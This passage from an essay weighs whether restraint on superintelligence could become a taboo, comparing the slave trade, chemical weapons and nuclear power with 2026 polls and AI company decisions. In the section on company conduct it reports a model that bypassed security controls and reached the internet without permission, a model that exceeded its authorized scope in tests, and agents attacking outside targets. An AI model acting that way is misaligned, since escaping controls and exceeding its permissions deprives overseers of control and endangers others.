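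Even people who distrust AI want its potential benefits. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports a September survey of 2,051 American adults in which pessimism outweighed optimism. Most respondents still thought AI could lead to medical and scientific breakthroughs, and very few wanted to stop it completely.

AI's benefits may be the most serious obstacle to a taboo. A weapons ban deprives soldiers of one way to fight, while a broad ban on AI development would deprive nearly everyone of help they have or hope for, to avoid a danger most of them have never seen. The parents of a sick child, for example, would have a legitimate reason to want the next model built, because it might help their child.

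### Keeping the useful part

States avoided this problem with chemical and nuclear technology by forbidding the weapons and keeping the civilian uses. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets waterworks use chlorine, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty affirms its members' right to peaceful nuclear energy. The separation has never been complete. India made the plutonium for its first nuclear test, in 1974, in a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use. Still, weapons and civilian uses were separate enough for civilian industry to continue.

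Some opponents of superintelligence want to divide AI in the same way. In September 2026, US Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced a bill that would ban superintelligence permanently but pause other advanced AI development only until a federal regulator sets safety rules (Sanders's office, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*). Sanders is the first prominent American politician to propose an outright ban, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026).

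Anthony Aguirre, a physicist at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for such a ban, makes a technical argument for the division. He thinks the danger comes from systems that combine autonomy, generality and high intelligence, and that people could get most of what they want from tools that lack at least one of these. AlphaFold, for example, is better than any biologist at one task but can do nothing else. A halt on training bigger models would also let people keep the chatbots they already have.

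Horowitz and Kahn (2025), in *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance*, see no such division. They argue that AI's value to a state rises gradually with its performance, whereas a state either has nuclear weapons or does not. They allow that superintelligence might change this by giving its creator a lasting lead, but call the idea ambiguous and unproven. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, fears superintelligence far more, but he also sees useful and dangerous AI as stages of the same development. He has compared AI to nuclear weapons that spit out gold until one grows large enough to ignite the atmosphere.

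Civilian and military uses can still be separated when they rely on the same technology. The same centrifuges can enrich uranium for power stations and for bombs, and a country that has enriched uranium to about 5 per cent, the level most power stations need, has already done well over half the work of reaching the 90 per cent typical of bombs. Countries have kept the two uses apart, to the extent that they have, partly because an ordinary power station gains nothing from richer fuel. But there is no known level at which more AI capability stops being useful to civilians. Doctors and engineers will nearly always prefer the better model, and developers have moved towards general models because one of them can do the work of many specialised tools.

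Superintelligence is fairly easy to separate from the benefits people already enjoy, but much harder to separate from the ones they hope for. This still helps the case for restraint, because people usually mind losing something more than never getting it. But the advantage shrinks with each release, because a capability people only hope for this year may be part of somebody's job next year, and a ban would then take it away.

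### What Britain paid to end the slave trade

Britain's campaign against the Atlantic slave trade is probably the best evidence that a country can reject something very profitable on moral grounds. British ships carried 52 per cent of the slaves transported between 1791 and 1805, and British colonies grew more than half of the world's sugar. Parliament abolished the trade in 1807 anyway, and Britain then spent sixty years making other countries stop. *Explaining Costly International Moral Action* (Kaufmann and Pape, 1999) estimates that this cost an average of 1.78 per cent of national income a year, though its itemised costs add up to slightly more. By comparison, rich countries' development aid without commercial conditions averaged 0.23 per cent of national product between 1975 and 1996. About 5,000 Britons also died in the campaign, mainly of disease.

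Ships, courts and diplomacy accounted for only 0.05 points of the total. Most of the rest was money that Britons could have earned or saved, including 0.55 points from the slave trade itself, 0.54 from exports to the West Indian colonies and 0.24 from cheaper sugar. The cost was therefore mainly forgone benefits, as it would be with AI, and it fell on nearly all of British society. Some people accepted it knowingly, including 769 Sheffield cutlers who petitioned against the trade in 1789 although they expected to lose sales in Africa.

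Disapproval alone did not bring this about. Most Britons already thought slavery immoral by the mid-eighteenth century, but hardly anyone organized against it before the 1780s. *Making Sense of Moral Change*, Asterisk's interview with the historian Christopher Brown, discusses this gap between disapproval and action at length.

Kaufmann and Pape attribute the change to religion and political luck. Dissenters, Protestants outside the Church of England such as Methodists, Baptists and Quakers, formed the core of the antislavery movement. They saw slavery as part of a wider corruption that included the aristocracy and the established church. They expected God to punish England for it, so the price of sugar seemed unimportant to them compared with the nation's soul. Dissenters made up only about a fifth of the electorate after the reform of 1832, but the two main parties were so evenly matched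 that neither could safely offend them. Kaufmann and Pape call this kind of bargain between politicians and moral campaigners a "saintly logroll".

Marginal Revolution's *The British War on Slavery* (2025) reports a newer study, by Gwee and Tan, of parliamentary votes on ending the navy's anti-slavery patrols. They found that members supported the patrols mainly because they opposed slavery on principle. This is compatible with the earlier explanation, since electoral arithmetic can explain why so many members held that conviction.

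Public willingness to pay had a limit. From 1835 to 1846 Britons paid at least £5 million a year extra for sugar because duties kept slave-grown sugar out. Then a mass movement for cheaper sugar prevailed, and Parliament equalized the duties. By Kaufmann and Pape's account, this was the only time a mass movement opposed the abolitionists. By the late 1840s slave exports from West Africa had risen to more than 78,000 people a year, close to the record. It took a civil war to end slavery in the United States, where slave owners had far more wealth and power.

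The abolitionists asked Britons to stop harming people who were already suffering. Opponents of superintelligence make a harder request, that people give up a hoped-for benefit because of a harm that has not happened. But the harm would fall on those people too, so they would have a selfish reason to agree if they believed the warning. The British case also shows that a norm can require heavy sacrifices at first and later become internalized. The Royal Navy had to force Brazil to comply in 1850, whereas today no government would consider reopening the Atlantic slave trade.

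### Technologies that people have done without

Societies have also turned down useful technologies much less dramatically. AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* draws on Jeffrey Heninger's research into three such cases.

Some scientists have proposed cooling the planet by spreading reflective particles in the upper atmosphere. AI Impacts estimates that this could be worth $1–10 trillion a year and cost a thousandth of that, but opposition from climate scientists and activists has prevented most of the research. Many countries have banned nuclear power or made it very expensive, in some cases giving up tens of billions of dollars a year. Researchers might have had Covid vaccines more than a month earlier if they had deliberately infected volunteers to test them, but nobody ran such a trial until after regulators had approved several vaccines on ordinary evidence.

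AI Impacts is least sure about who could have profited from these gains. Cleaner air benefits everyone a little, and a vaccine maker would not necessarily have earned more by finishing a month early. But AI companies can charge their users directly, so someone always has a strong reason to continue.

The legal scholar Matthijs Maas has compiled a longer list, which includes weather weapons, nuclear-powered aircraft and most of the thirty-odd nuclear weapons programmes that states started or considered. He argues that people underestimate how often restraint happens because they remember the weapons that governments built and forget the ones they abandoned. That is a fair point, but not every abandoned project shows moral restraint. Maas says that cost, doubts about feasibility and bureaucratic rivalry explain some of his cases, and that the motives are often hard to establish. He also names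 conditions that made restraint easier, such as long and uncertain development with nothing to sell in the meantime, or a single institution in charge. AI developers have something to sell at every stage, and many of them are competing.

Human cloning is a purer case of people rejecting a technology out of revulsion. Scientists cloned a sheep in 1996, but no one has credibly shown a cloned human baby, and dozens of countries ban attempts to make one. Britain outlawed reproductive cloning in 2001 but let researchers clone embryos for study, so it could ban one use without giving up the other. The ban also required little sacrifice, since few people wanted a cloned child and those who could not conceive had other options.

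Opposition can fade when the benefit is larger, as it did with in vitro fertilization (IVF). Many people found the idea of a "test-tube baby" repugnant before the first one was born in 1978. She was healthy, infertile couples badly wanted the treatment, and more than ten million births have followed. The Catholic Church still objects, but most people in rich countries no longer do.

The norm against editing human embryos, which survived He Jiankui's experiment, has so far been more like the norm against cloning. Most couples who carry an inherited disease can have their embryos tested instead, so few need editing. If editing could one day protect the children of healthy parents from common diseases, many more people would want it. In 2025 American start-ups began raising money for research towards that goal.

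| | Benefit forgone | Who went without | What they had instead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slave trade (Britain) | About 1.8% of national income a year | Most of British society | Other trade, dearer sugar |
| Cooling the planet | Perhaps $1–10 trillion a year | People harmed by warming | Cuts in emissions |
| Nuclear power | Tens of billions of dollars a year in some countries | Electricity users, people near coal plants | Electricity from other fuels |
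| Covid infection trials | Vaccines a month or more sooner | People who fell ill in the meantime | Vaccines from ordinary trials |
| Human cloning | Small | A few would-be parents | IVF, donors, adoption |
| Embryo editing | Small so far | Carriers of inherited disease | Embryo testing |
| Superintelligence | Unknown, possibly enormous | Potentially everyone | Today's AI and narrower tools |

In all the historical cases, people had a tolerable substitute or hardly noticed what they were missing. None involved taking away a product that hundreds of millions of people used every week. The record therefore gives little hope for a taboo on AI in general. It is more encouraging for a taboo on superintelligence, because existing AI would serve as the substitute. However, many people might find it inadequate if they believed a cure for cancer was within reach.

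AI Impacts also concludes that norms restrained these technologies best when they reinforced a regulation. An executive who proposed building a reactor without a safety licence would ruin their reputation, even among people who like nuclear power. This lesson fits AI fairly well, since people could likewise condemn training a frontier model without permission even if they did not think AI was evil.

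### What people tell pollsters

Pollsters have questioned Americans most closely, and most of them want AI to slow down. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September, 30 per cent of adults said American AI companies should stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, and 47 per cent said they should slow down. Only 14 per cent preferred the current pace and 5 per cent a faster one. The Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) describes a poll by the Associated Press and NORC, a research centre, in which 64 per cent said AI was developing too fast and 8 per cent too slowly. About three-quarters of Democrats and half of Republicans thought it too fast.

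Support for a ban on superintelligence varies with the question asked. In a September 2026 poll by Data for Progress, 68 per cent of more than 1,300 likely voters backed the Sanders proposal, according to the progressive news site Common Dreams. But the proposal combined the ban with a pause, so the figure does not show how many wanted the ban alone. *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) describes a survey in which just over half of voters opposed companies building superintelligence. The Future of Life Institute (2025), a campaign group, found in its own poll that just under two-thirds of adults supported an immediate pause until developers had proved advanced AI safe. Most respondents still expected somebody to build superhuman AI.

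These are large majorities, but they mostly want caution. The 30 per cent who would stop powerful AI would stop it only until it had been evaluated. Quinnipiac also found that 69 per cent thought it important to keep competing with China. Public Citizen's *AI Polling Memo* (2026) summarizes a March 2026 Ipsos poll in which 66 per cent agreed that AI development needs to slow down and 76 per cent agreed that people need to keep up with it.

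People's use of AI and their reasons for opposing data centres also suggest something short of revulsion. An earlier Quinnipiac University Poll, in March 2026, found that Americans were using AI more even as they thought worse of it. Texas Scorecard's *Poll Finds Americans Are Increasingly Opposed to Data Center Construction* (2026) reports that 65 per cent of the 1,397 adults in that poll opposed an AI data centre in their community. Opponents' most common reasons included electricity costs (72 per cent) and water use (64 per cent). People who object to electricity costs might drop that objection if their bills were lower.

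Pollsters could test for revulsion towards AI more directly. In 2016 the psychologists Sydney Scott, Yoel Inbar and Paul Rozin published a survey in which they asked opponents of genetically modified food whether it should be prohibited no matter how great the benefits and how minor the risks. About 45 per cent of the whole sample said yes. The headline poll questions on AI are about pace and rules, so they cannot show how many people would reject superintelligence even if it were safe. The food survey is also a warning to campaigners, because most Americans eat genetically modified food, including maize, despite this absolute opposition.

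### Could a moral backlash change this?

Geoffrey Miller, an American evolutionary psychologist, predicted in 2023 that job losses, sexual uses of AI and AI-assisted violence would provoke a moral backlash against AI within twenty years. In his account, people would come to see AI researchers as evil, and skilled workers, investors and suppliers would leave the field faster than any law could make them. He regards the enormous benefits predicted for advanced AI as speculative, and thinks the public would stop believing in them once AI carried a stigma.

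Part of this prediction looks correct so far. Government Technology's *How many Americans are worried that AI will make their jobs obsolete?* (2026) reports that the share of Americans who expected AI to reduce job opportunities rose from 56 to 70 per cent in the year to March 2026. Gallup (2026) found that attitudes to AI had become less favourable after improving for two years, especially among young adults. Axios' *2028 Dems dodge on Bernie's push to pause AI* (2026) reports that candidates of both parties have backed pauses on building data centres.

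People have not begun to desert the AI industry, however. Bloomberg's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (March 2026) reported that Amazon, Meta, Google and Microsoft planned to spend $650 billion that year, and there is little sign that landlords or relatives shun the people who build AI. Miller's argument about benefits also works better for technologies that most people never use directly. The public had to rely on experts to judge the benefits of nuclear power, but anyone with a phone can try a chatbot and judge whether it is useful.

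A backlash driven by anger at layoffs, faked nude pictures and electricity bills might also produce many rules without restricting the training of superintelligence. The many scandals over sex and violence on the internet did not make the internet taboo, though they did produce strong norms against particular uses such as child pornography. Quinnipiac found that 52 per cent of Americans worried more about people using AI to do harm, while 33 per cent worried more about AI agents acting on their own.

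Kaufmann and Pape's history suggests another route. The abolitionists won without converting the nation, by linking a distant cause to grievances at home and by controlling votes that both parties needed. Some of these conditions exist in the United States. Elections are close, concern about AI crosses party lines, and the AP-NORC poll found that few Americans think either party handles the issue better. The country seems to lack a large bloc that would vote on AI above everything else, as many Methodists did on slavery. If one formed, it would first produce legislation, and any internalized norm would develop only after people had lived under that legislation for years.

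### When a taboo does harm

A taboo on a useful technology may be wrong as well as hard to create. Nuclear power is the usual example. AI Impacts says that safety regulation has made reactors in the United States ten times as expensive to build, and that replacing American coal plants with nuclear ones could save tens of billions of dollars a year. Germany began closing its reactors after the Fukushima accident in 2011. The economists Stephen Jarvis, Olivier Deschenes and Akshaya Jha estimated in 2022 that the first closures cost €3–8 billion a year, mostly from deaths caused by additional coal smoke.

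The stigma also spread well beyond the original danger. After the Chernobyl disaster of 1986, much of the public wanted to abolish reactors rather than build safer ones. Hospitals dropped the word "nuclear" from the name of magnetic resonance imaging, which involves no radioactivity. A stigma can also perpetuate itself. Engineers who build few reactors do not learn to build them cheaply. Opponents of deliberately cooling the planet say no one has shown it to be safe, but they also oppose the experiments that might do so.

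An AI taboo could go wrong in the same ways. If people came to see all work on powerful models as disgraceful, they would probably condemn safety researchers too. Nobody would then produce the evidence that was supposed to end the ban, and patients would wait for treatments because of a danger that might have been small or manageable.

One reply is that taboos go too far on purpose. In *A case for AI taboos*, Schneider proposes small ones for daily life, such as never passing on a chatbot's raw output or giving a chatbot a human name. He admits that taboos have drawbacks and that the reasoning behind them can be plainly wrong. He defends them because people overestimate their self-control and think the warning applies to somebody else. AI developers who believe they are the careful ones may be making this mistake, and a taboo would not depend on their judgement.

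The weightier reply is that the two dangers differ in size. Two reactors are roughly twice as risky as one, and even Chernobyl left most of Europe habitable, whereas a single superintelligence might endanger everyone. A rough calculation shows how much this matters. If superintelligence would save *d* lives a year, a delay of *t* years costs *td* lives. In a world of *N* people, the delay saves more lives than it costs, on average, if it lowers the probability of a catastrophe that kills everyone by more than

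*td*/*N*.

About 60 million people die each year. If superintelligence would prevent half of those deaths, which is a very generous assumption, a ten-year delay would mean about 300 million more deaths. To offset them, the delay would have to lower the risk of superintelligence killing all 8.2 billion people alive today by about 3.7 percentage points. Those who fear superintelligence most put the risk far above that, while sceptics put it close to zero, so the calculation does not settle their dispute. It also counts only people alive now, and including future generations would make the delay easier to justify.

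The same calculation gives less support to long bans. A fifty-year delay would have to lower the risk by about 18 points, and a permanent ban would keep causing deaths even after researchers had learned how to make the technology safe. The nuclear example is therefore a stronger argument against the permanent ban in the Sanders bill than against its temporary pause, which a regulator could end.

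## Do commercial incentives prevent restraint from taking hold?

Patients and chatbot users would lose something in a long halt, but the companies that train the models would be affected first. These companies also decide, month to month, whether to continue. Governments made nearly all the decisions behind the nuclear and chemical taboos, and the firms that supplied plutonium or chlorine had little say in whether anyone used the weapons. A restraint on frontier development or superintelligence could become internalized only if AI companies' executives, investors and employees accepted it, along with ministers and military officers.

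### Who would have to be convinced

In the United States, the president alone can order a nuclear launch. Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, compares this power with that of company heads such as Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, who decide as individuals whether to release models that could harm millions of people. The harm would come later and less directly than from a bomb, through misuse of the model. Gibbons finds the comparison useful mainly as a warning against leaving so much to one person. Members of Congress have tried to limit the president's power to use nuclear weapons first, and most Americans tell pollsters they are uncomfortable with that power.

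If only a few people need convincing, a norm could start quickly, but it could also disappear when one of them leaves. The first President Bush inherited more than forty years of nuclear non-use and a staff who took it for granted, but the next head of an AI company will inherit nothing comparable.

Investors have limited formal power to block restraint, at least at Anthropic, which listed its shares in November 2026. Kahawatungu's *Anthropic S-1 IPO Filing* (2026) reports that seven co-founders hold 50.1 per cent of the vote through a single share, while the Long-Term Benefit Trust elects most of the board. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, working from the same prospectus, concludes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026) that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. Shareholders who dislike a pause therefore can't vote it down, though they can sell their shares.

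Engineers can refuse to do the work or do it for another company. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) says that many recruits chose Anthropic because of some responsible practice, and that he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why they did so. He says those companies then nearly always become more interested in the practice. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes this approach but suspects that some candidates name a safety practice because they think it will help them get the job.

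Engineers do not all favour restraint, either. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) mentions an Axios report that some Anthropic employees expect humanity to hand authority safely to superintelligent systems. Amodei has rejected the idea and disputed the report. Engineers may also be losing their leverage, because a norm among them restrains a company only as long as the company needs them. Anthropic said that its model, Claude, wrote more than 90 per cent of the contributions to its code in September, according to *Anthropic revised S-1* (Financial Express, 2026).

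### The money at stake

Anthropic's revenue reached $33.24 billion in the first nine months of 2026, compared with $4.59 billion in all of 2025, according to Mint's *Anthropic made $33 billion in 9 months* (2026). American rules require audited annual accounts in a prospectus but allow unaudited interim ones, so the 2026 revenue figure and the net loss of $104 billion are best treated as unaudited. Most of that loss was an accounting effect of the company's rising value. The business itself roughly broke even, with an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter and an operating loss of $567 million in the third.

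Anthropic has also committed to spending about $895 billion, nearly all of it on computing, which equals about thirteen years of revenue at the third-quarter rate. These contracts push the company to keep selling better models whatever its founders believe, because revenue from customers must eventually cover the cost. But the pressure is not immediate. Mowshowitz calculates that Anthropic had $131 billion on hand in October, before it raised another $81 billion by selling shares. It can easily afford to wait six weeks, and probably much longer, but a halt lasting decades, such as MIRI has in mind, would be much harder to afford.

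### Why chemical companies helped and drug companies resisted

Commercial interests have hindered one arms treaty and helped another. In 1926 the American Chemical Society, the professional body for American chemists, campaigned against the Geneva Protocol, and the United States did not ratify it until 1975. By the late 1980s the chemical industry had changed sides. By then Iraq had used gas against Iranians, and newspapers had revealed that a West German firm helped Libya build a poison gas plant. At a conference in Canberra in 1989, industry representatives promised to support a treaty banning chemical weapons. The Chemical Manufacturers Association, the American trade body, advised the negotiators, and companies let officials rehearse inspections at their plants.

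The chemical industry's support mattered again in 1997, when conservative senators were holding up the Chemical Weapons Convention. Three years after taking effect, the convention would forbid members to trade certain weapon ingredients with countries that had not joined. Its trade association warned that American companies could lose as much as $600 million a year in exports, about one per cent of the industry's total, if the United States did not join. The Senate approved the convention by 74 votes to 26, five days before it took effect.

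In 1995 diplomats began negotiating a protocol to add inspections to the Biological Weapons Convention, and drug and biotechnology companies objected to part of it. The American drug makers' association accepted investigations where there was evidence of a breach, but opposed routine visits. In July 2001 the American government rejected the draft, arguing that it would not catch cheats and would endanger national security and confidential business information. The government also wanted to protect its own research on defence against germs, so the companies' opposition was not the only reason the protocol failed.

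The chemical industry had very little business at stake. Almost nobody sold nerve agents, and the ingredients with civilian uses, such as a mustard gas precursor that also goes into ballpoint ink, were a tiny part of its sales. Drug makers did not sell weapons either, but a whole company might depend on one product, and an inspector's swab might pick up the microbe used to make it. Chemical companies also had secrets, but they had spent years negotiating how to protect them, and the Chemical Weapons Convention lets managers cover equipment and limit where inspectors go. Drug makers also had less to gain from a treaty, because they did not expect to lose exports on the scale that chemical companies did if their government stayed out.

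| | Chemical companies | Drug and biotechnology companies | Frontier AI companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business at stake | Very little | Little, unless a key secret leaked | Most of it, under a long halt on training |
| Loss if their government stayed out | Up to $600 million a year (US) | Little | None so far |
| Main secrets | Processes, with negotiated protection | Microbes and processes that a sample might reveal | Model weights and training methods |
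| Inspectors they accepted | International | Their own regulators | Auditors and evaluators, partly of their own choice |

How well the comparison fits AI depends on which restraint is proposed. Keeping machines out of nuclear launch decisions would cost AI companies almost nothing, so they could support it as easily as chemical companies supported a ban on nerve gas. A halt on frontier training, by contrast, would stop them from developing the product they were founded to build.

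Governments could copy the Chemical Weapons Convention's trade penalty in an AI agreement. If members refused to sell chips or cloud services to developers in non-member countries, or to let those developers serve customers in member countries, the developers would have a reason to want their own governments to join. This would work only if the members included the main markets and chip makers. American chemical companies wanted the United States to join the convention because so many of their customers were in countries that already had.

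AI companies have so far been more open with their secrets than the drug makers' example would suggest. Anthropic now gives outside evaluators nearly the same access as an employee. But drug makers also let their own government's inspectors in regularly, and resisted routine visits by an international body. AI companies have not yet faced inspectors chosen partly by a rival government.

### Does racing always pay?

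A more general argument holds that competition makes restraint on AI nearly hopeless. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (Dasdan, 2025), a preliminary paper written with help from AI systems, lists five conditions under which sensible individual choices produce a result that everyone regrets: (1) many independent actors each choose whether to advance or hold back; (2) advancing harms the others; (3) each actor gains more by advancing than by holding back, whatever the others do; (4) everyone would be better off if all held back; and (5) nobody can enforce an agreement to do so. Dasdan finds all five in the development of advanced AI.

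The weak point in Dasdan's argument is the claim that racing is better for a company than restraint whatever its rivals do. He also argues that even the likely winner should prefer universal restraint, because it would probably release an unsafe system before it could control it, and would lose more than it gained. If so, a company whose rivals were holding back would do worse by racing alone, and racing would not always be the better choice.

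Some invented numbers show how much this changes. Higher figures are better for the company.

| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Danger ignored: company holds back | 10 | 6 |
| Danger ignored: company races | 12 | 8 |
| Danger counted: company holds back | 10 | 3 |
| Danger counted: company races | 9 | 4 |

If both companies ignore the danger, each does better by racing, so they end up with 8 points each instead of 10. In the lower rows, each company loses 3 points if one races and 4 if both do, because a disaster would hurt everyone. Each company then does best by doing whatever it expects the other to do. In this situation, which game theorists call an assurance game, mutual restraint can last without punishment as long as each company believes that the danger is real and that the other will hold back.

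Dasdan admits that executives may discount the danger, which would return them to the upper rows. So the dispute is partly about what a few executives believe. OpenAI's description of its position fits the lower rows. According to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), the company complains that it has to make major safety decisions without knowing whether rivals follow comparable standards. But a company that simply wanted to race would also have reason to say this.

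Dasdan then compares AI with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons on eight points, including strategic value, verification, substitutes and cost of entry, and puts AI in the worst position on every one. He is right that AI brings both economic and military gains, while gas never did. Other comparisons are too simple. He treats biological weapons plants as observable, although the Soviet Union hid its programme for most of two decades. He also calls the cost of entering AI low, at hundreds of millions of dollars, citing DeepSeek, the Chinese developer that reached high performance cheaply in early 2025. But Anthropic evidently expects to need a thousand times as much to stay in front.

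### Prestige and stigma

One of Dasdan's eight points concerns reputation, which accounts for much of a taboo's effect. He argues that chemical weapons bring stigma while leading in AI brings prestige, so a developer who holds back looks weak. He offers no evidence for his claim about AI, but it isn't hard to find. Anthropic has just raised more money in its initial public offering than any company before it, and the Nobel committee has honoured the makers of AlphaFold.

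But Dasdan compares an old norm with a young technology. Fritz Haber, the chemist who directed Germany's chlorine attack in 1915, received the 1918 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for making ammonia from the air. Some foreign scientists protested, but his part in gas warfare did not ruin him. AI's prestige in 2026 is therefore weak evidence of its reputation in thirty years.

A single product can also bring stigma on a company. In the late 1960s American students protested against recruiters from Dow Chemical because it made napalm, the burning gel that American aircraft dropped on Vietnam. Napalm brought in well under one per cent of Dow's sales. The company defended making it as a duty to the government, and stopped in 1969 after losing the contract. A frontier developer facing similar protests could not give up frontier models so easily.

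Caution has lately brought some prestige. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 per cent on 30 November, the day it announced that it was delaying its next model. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical blog post, points out that index funds had to buy the shares that day, so the delay may have had little to do with the rise. Still, investors did not treat the delay as a disaster.

Still, praise for caution falls far short of a taboo. A chemist who proposed making and selling nerve gas would appal their colleagues, whereas an engineer who leaves a cautious AI company for a less cautious one may disappoint a few friends but will probably be better paid and just as well respected.

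### What the companies did when restraint became costly

Wendt's three reasons for keeping a norm (force, self-interest and belief in it) apply to companies as well as states. The leading developers' conduct in 2026 gave outsiders several chances to tell which reason applied.

Anthropic's safety policy had committed it to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. In February the company dropped that commitment, and Semafor reported that it would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors. This is fairly strong evidence against internalized restraint, because the promise was meant for situations in which keeping it would hurt the company. An executive might sincerely reply that pausing alone only lets a less careful company take the lead, but outsiders would find that belief very hard to distinguish from self-interest.

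At the same time, Anthropic was holding back a finished model, Mythos. Constantin (2026), in *I take responsibility*, reports Amodei's statement that the company delayed it for four months for safety reasons and probably lost much of a several-month lead as a result. If so, this is the largest commercial sacrifice on this list, and no law required it. However, the account comes from Amodei himself, months later, and a company that releases a dangerous model also risks lawsuits and new regulation.

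OpenAI's pauses followed failures of its own systems. In August it announced that it had stopped part of its training for two weeks. In September it paused the training of its most capable models after one of them bypassed security controls and reached the internet without permission. OpenAI says it did this at a "real competitive cost". Later that month Reuters relayed a Wall Street Journal report that the company had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorized scope in internal tests. Self-interest could explain all of these decisions, since customers do not want an agent that exceeds its instructions. OpenAI deserves some credit for acting before anyone compelled it to, but its decisions do not show what it would do with a model that worked perfectly and was dangerous for other reasons.

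In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, dated 12 September, Amodei (2026) called for the whole industry to slow down because AI was speeding up its own development and OpenAI's agents had attacked outside targets in July. He thought a pause had made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about controlling stronger ones. Now, he argued, even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger. Of the three steps in his plan, Anthropic took only the first on its own, which was to admit outside evaluators. The second step depended on other companies and the third on other governments. Amodei appealed to self-interest by presenting coordination as a way to gain time "without sacrificing commercial advantage".

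He also linked to the "Pacing the Frontier" letter. An executive gives up little by signing a letter, and Dasdan notes that thousands of people signed the 2023 call for a pause but no pause followed. The White House accord, which six companies signed with President Trump on 29 September, has somewhat more demanding terms, including internal controls and external auditors, but it is voluntary and has no legal force. Signing it pleased a government that could impose stricter rules, so the companies need not have signed out of conviction.

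Anthropic's prospectus followed in October. Mowshowitz took it to mean that the company would admit evaluators but would not slow down unless the industry did. He also describes its central business plan as using AI to improve AI, and says Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals without it. *We Must Pace the Frontier* had said that this should proceed "very carefully, if at all". However, *Anthropic IPO filing to put AI investment boom to the test* (2026) quotes a warning in the prospectus that the company's use of AI in research may improve its models faster than its safety work can keep up.

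Mowshowitz's reading soon looked a little too bleak. On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had put off the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. He wanted better security and better alignment, meaning that the model acts as people intend, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, an Associated Press report. He said that no incident had prompted the decision, and he called six weeks substantial because American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reports that the company had also stopped the general release of new advanced models.

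Anthropic's delay is the best candidate for restraint out of conviction, since the company acted alone and had no accident to explain away. But there are reasons for doubt. Better security also protects the company's most valuable property from thieves. Tech Trenches notes that nobody outside the company saw the original training date or can check the new one, and that Anthropic released two new models ten days before its shares began trading. Its prospectus had already mentioned a delay of more than a month as a risk to investors. The Associated Press reports that METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier.

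Amodei's proposals give a rough idea of how much competition matters. Anthropic will wait 14 days after training a frontier model before using it to improve the next one. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, a Spanish-language summary, reports that he wants the law to impose an initial wait of 60 to 90 days on every frontier company. He would accept a wait four to six times as long if his rivals had to accept it too, although the two rules do not cover quite the same models. He also presents the company's measures as experiments rather than permanent commitments.

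| Action in 2026 | Cost to the company | Likeliest reason |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic drops its promise to pause (February) | None; it avoids one | Self-interest, or doubt that a lone pause helps |
| Anthropic holds back Mythos (February to June) | Much of its lead, by its own account | Conviction and self-interest |
| OpenAI pauses training (August and September) | Lost time | Self-interest after failures |
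| OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra (September) | A product launch | Self-interest |
| Six companies sign the White House accord (September) | Small | Self-interest, with some fear of regulation |
| Anthropic delays its next model (November) | At least six weeks | Conviction and self-interest |

Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, came closest to the language of a taboo. In an essay published on the same day as Amodei's, they proposed limits on how far superintelligence may surpass people, though these limits would rise as safety methods and human abilities improved. They added that OpenAI would rather never build superintelligence than build it in a way that gave up human control. Altman wrote that this position did not come naturally to him because he loves technological acceleration. But a rule against giving up human control would leave each developer to judge whether it was about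 to do so, and few would admit that they were.

### Those who would rather not slow down

Even the executives who favour slowing down refuse to stop. Amodei calls a halt "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, the benefits are great, and he thinks AI can be built safely. He says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* defends competition as a way to drive progress, give people choice and help prevent a concentration of power. These reasons are serious, but a company with a product to sell would be expected to find them persuasive.

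UA.News' *OpenAI 和 Anthropic 提议放缓人工智能的发展*, a Chinese-language overview, describes stronger opposition. Jensen Huang, who runs the chip maker Nvidia, disagrees that the industry needs to slow down, and the overview points out that fewer new models would mean fewer orders for Nvidia. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, accused Anthropic in 2025 of spreading fear to win rules that would protect it from competitors. The economist Alex Tabarrok doubts this because he thinks companies capture regulators slowly and behind closed doors, and lose influence once the public cares about an issue, as it now does about AI.

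Sacks's suspicion is still reasonable, because the leading developers might profit from a slower pace. The same overview quotes Reed Albergotti, an editor at Semafor, as saying that each increase in capability costs exponentially more. If companies all agreed to spend less, they could become profitable sooner. Such an agreement would work like a cartel, and American law generally forbids competitors to agree on limiting output. OpenAI has asked members of Congress whether a joint slowdown would be legal. The companies would be acting out of self-interest, and each would be tempted to cheat, as in most cartels.

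Amodei proposes making compliance compulsory, as it is for aircraft and medicines, because a single company that ignored the rules could endanger everyone. This restraint would be enforced, at least at first. The chemical industry's history suggests that companies can come to support such a rule, and that their managers may eventually stop thinking of it as a sacrifice, although chemical companies had almost nothing to give up.

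An earlier test may come in January. Amodei has promised to extend the delay if he is not satisfied with progress on safety. If a competitor releases a clearly better model before then and Anthropic still waits, that will be better evidence of conviction than anything an AI company did in 2026, provided the outside evaluators are free to say when training began.

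## Does a taboo need a catastrophe first?

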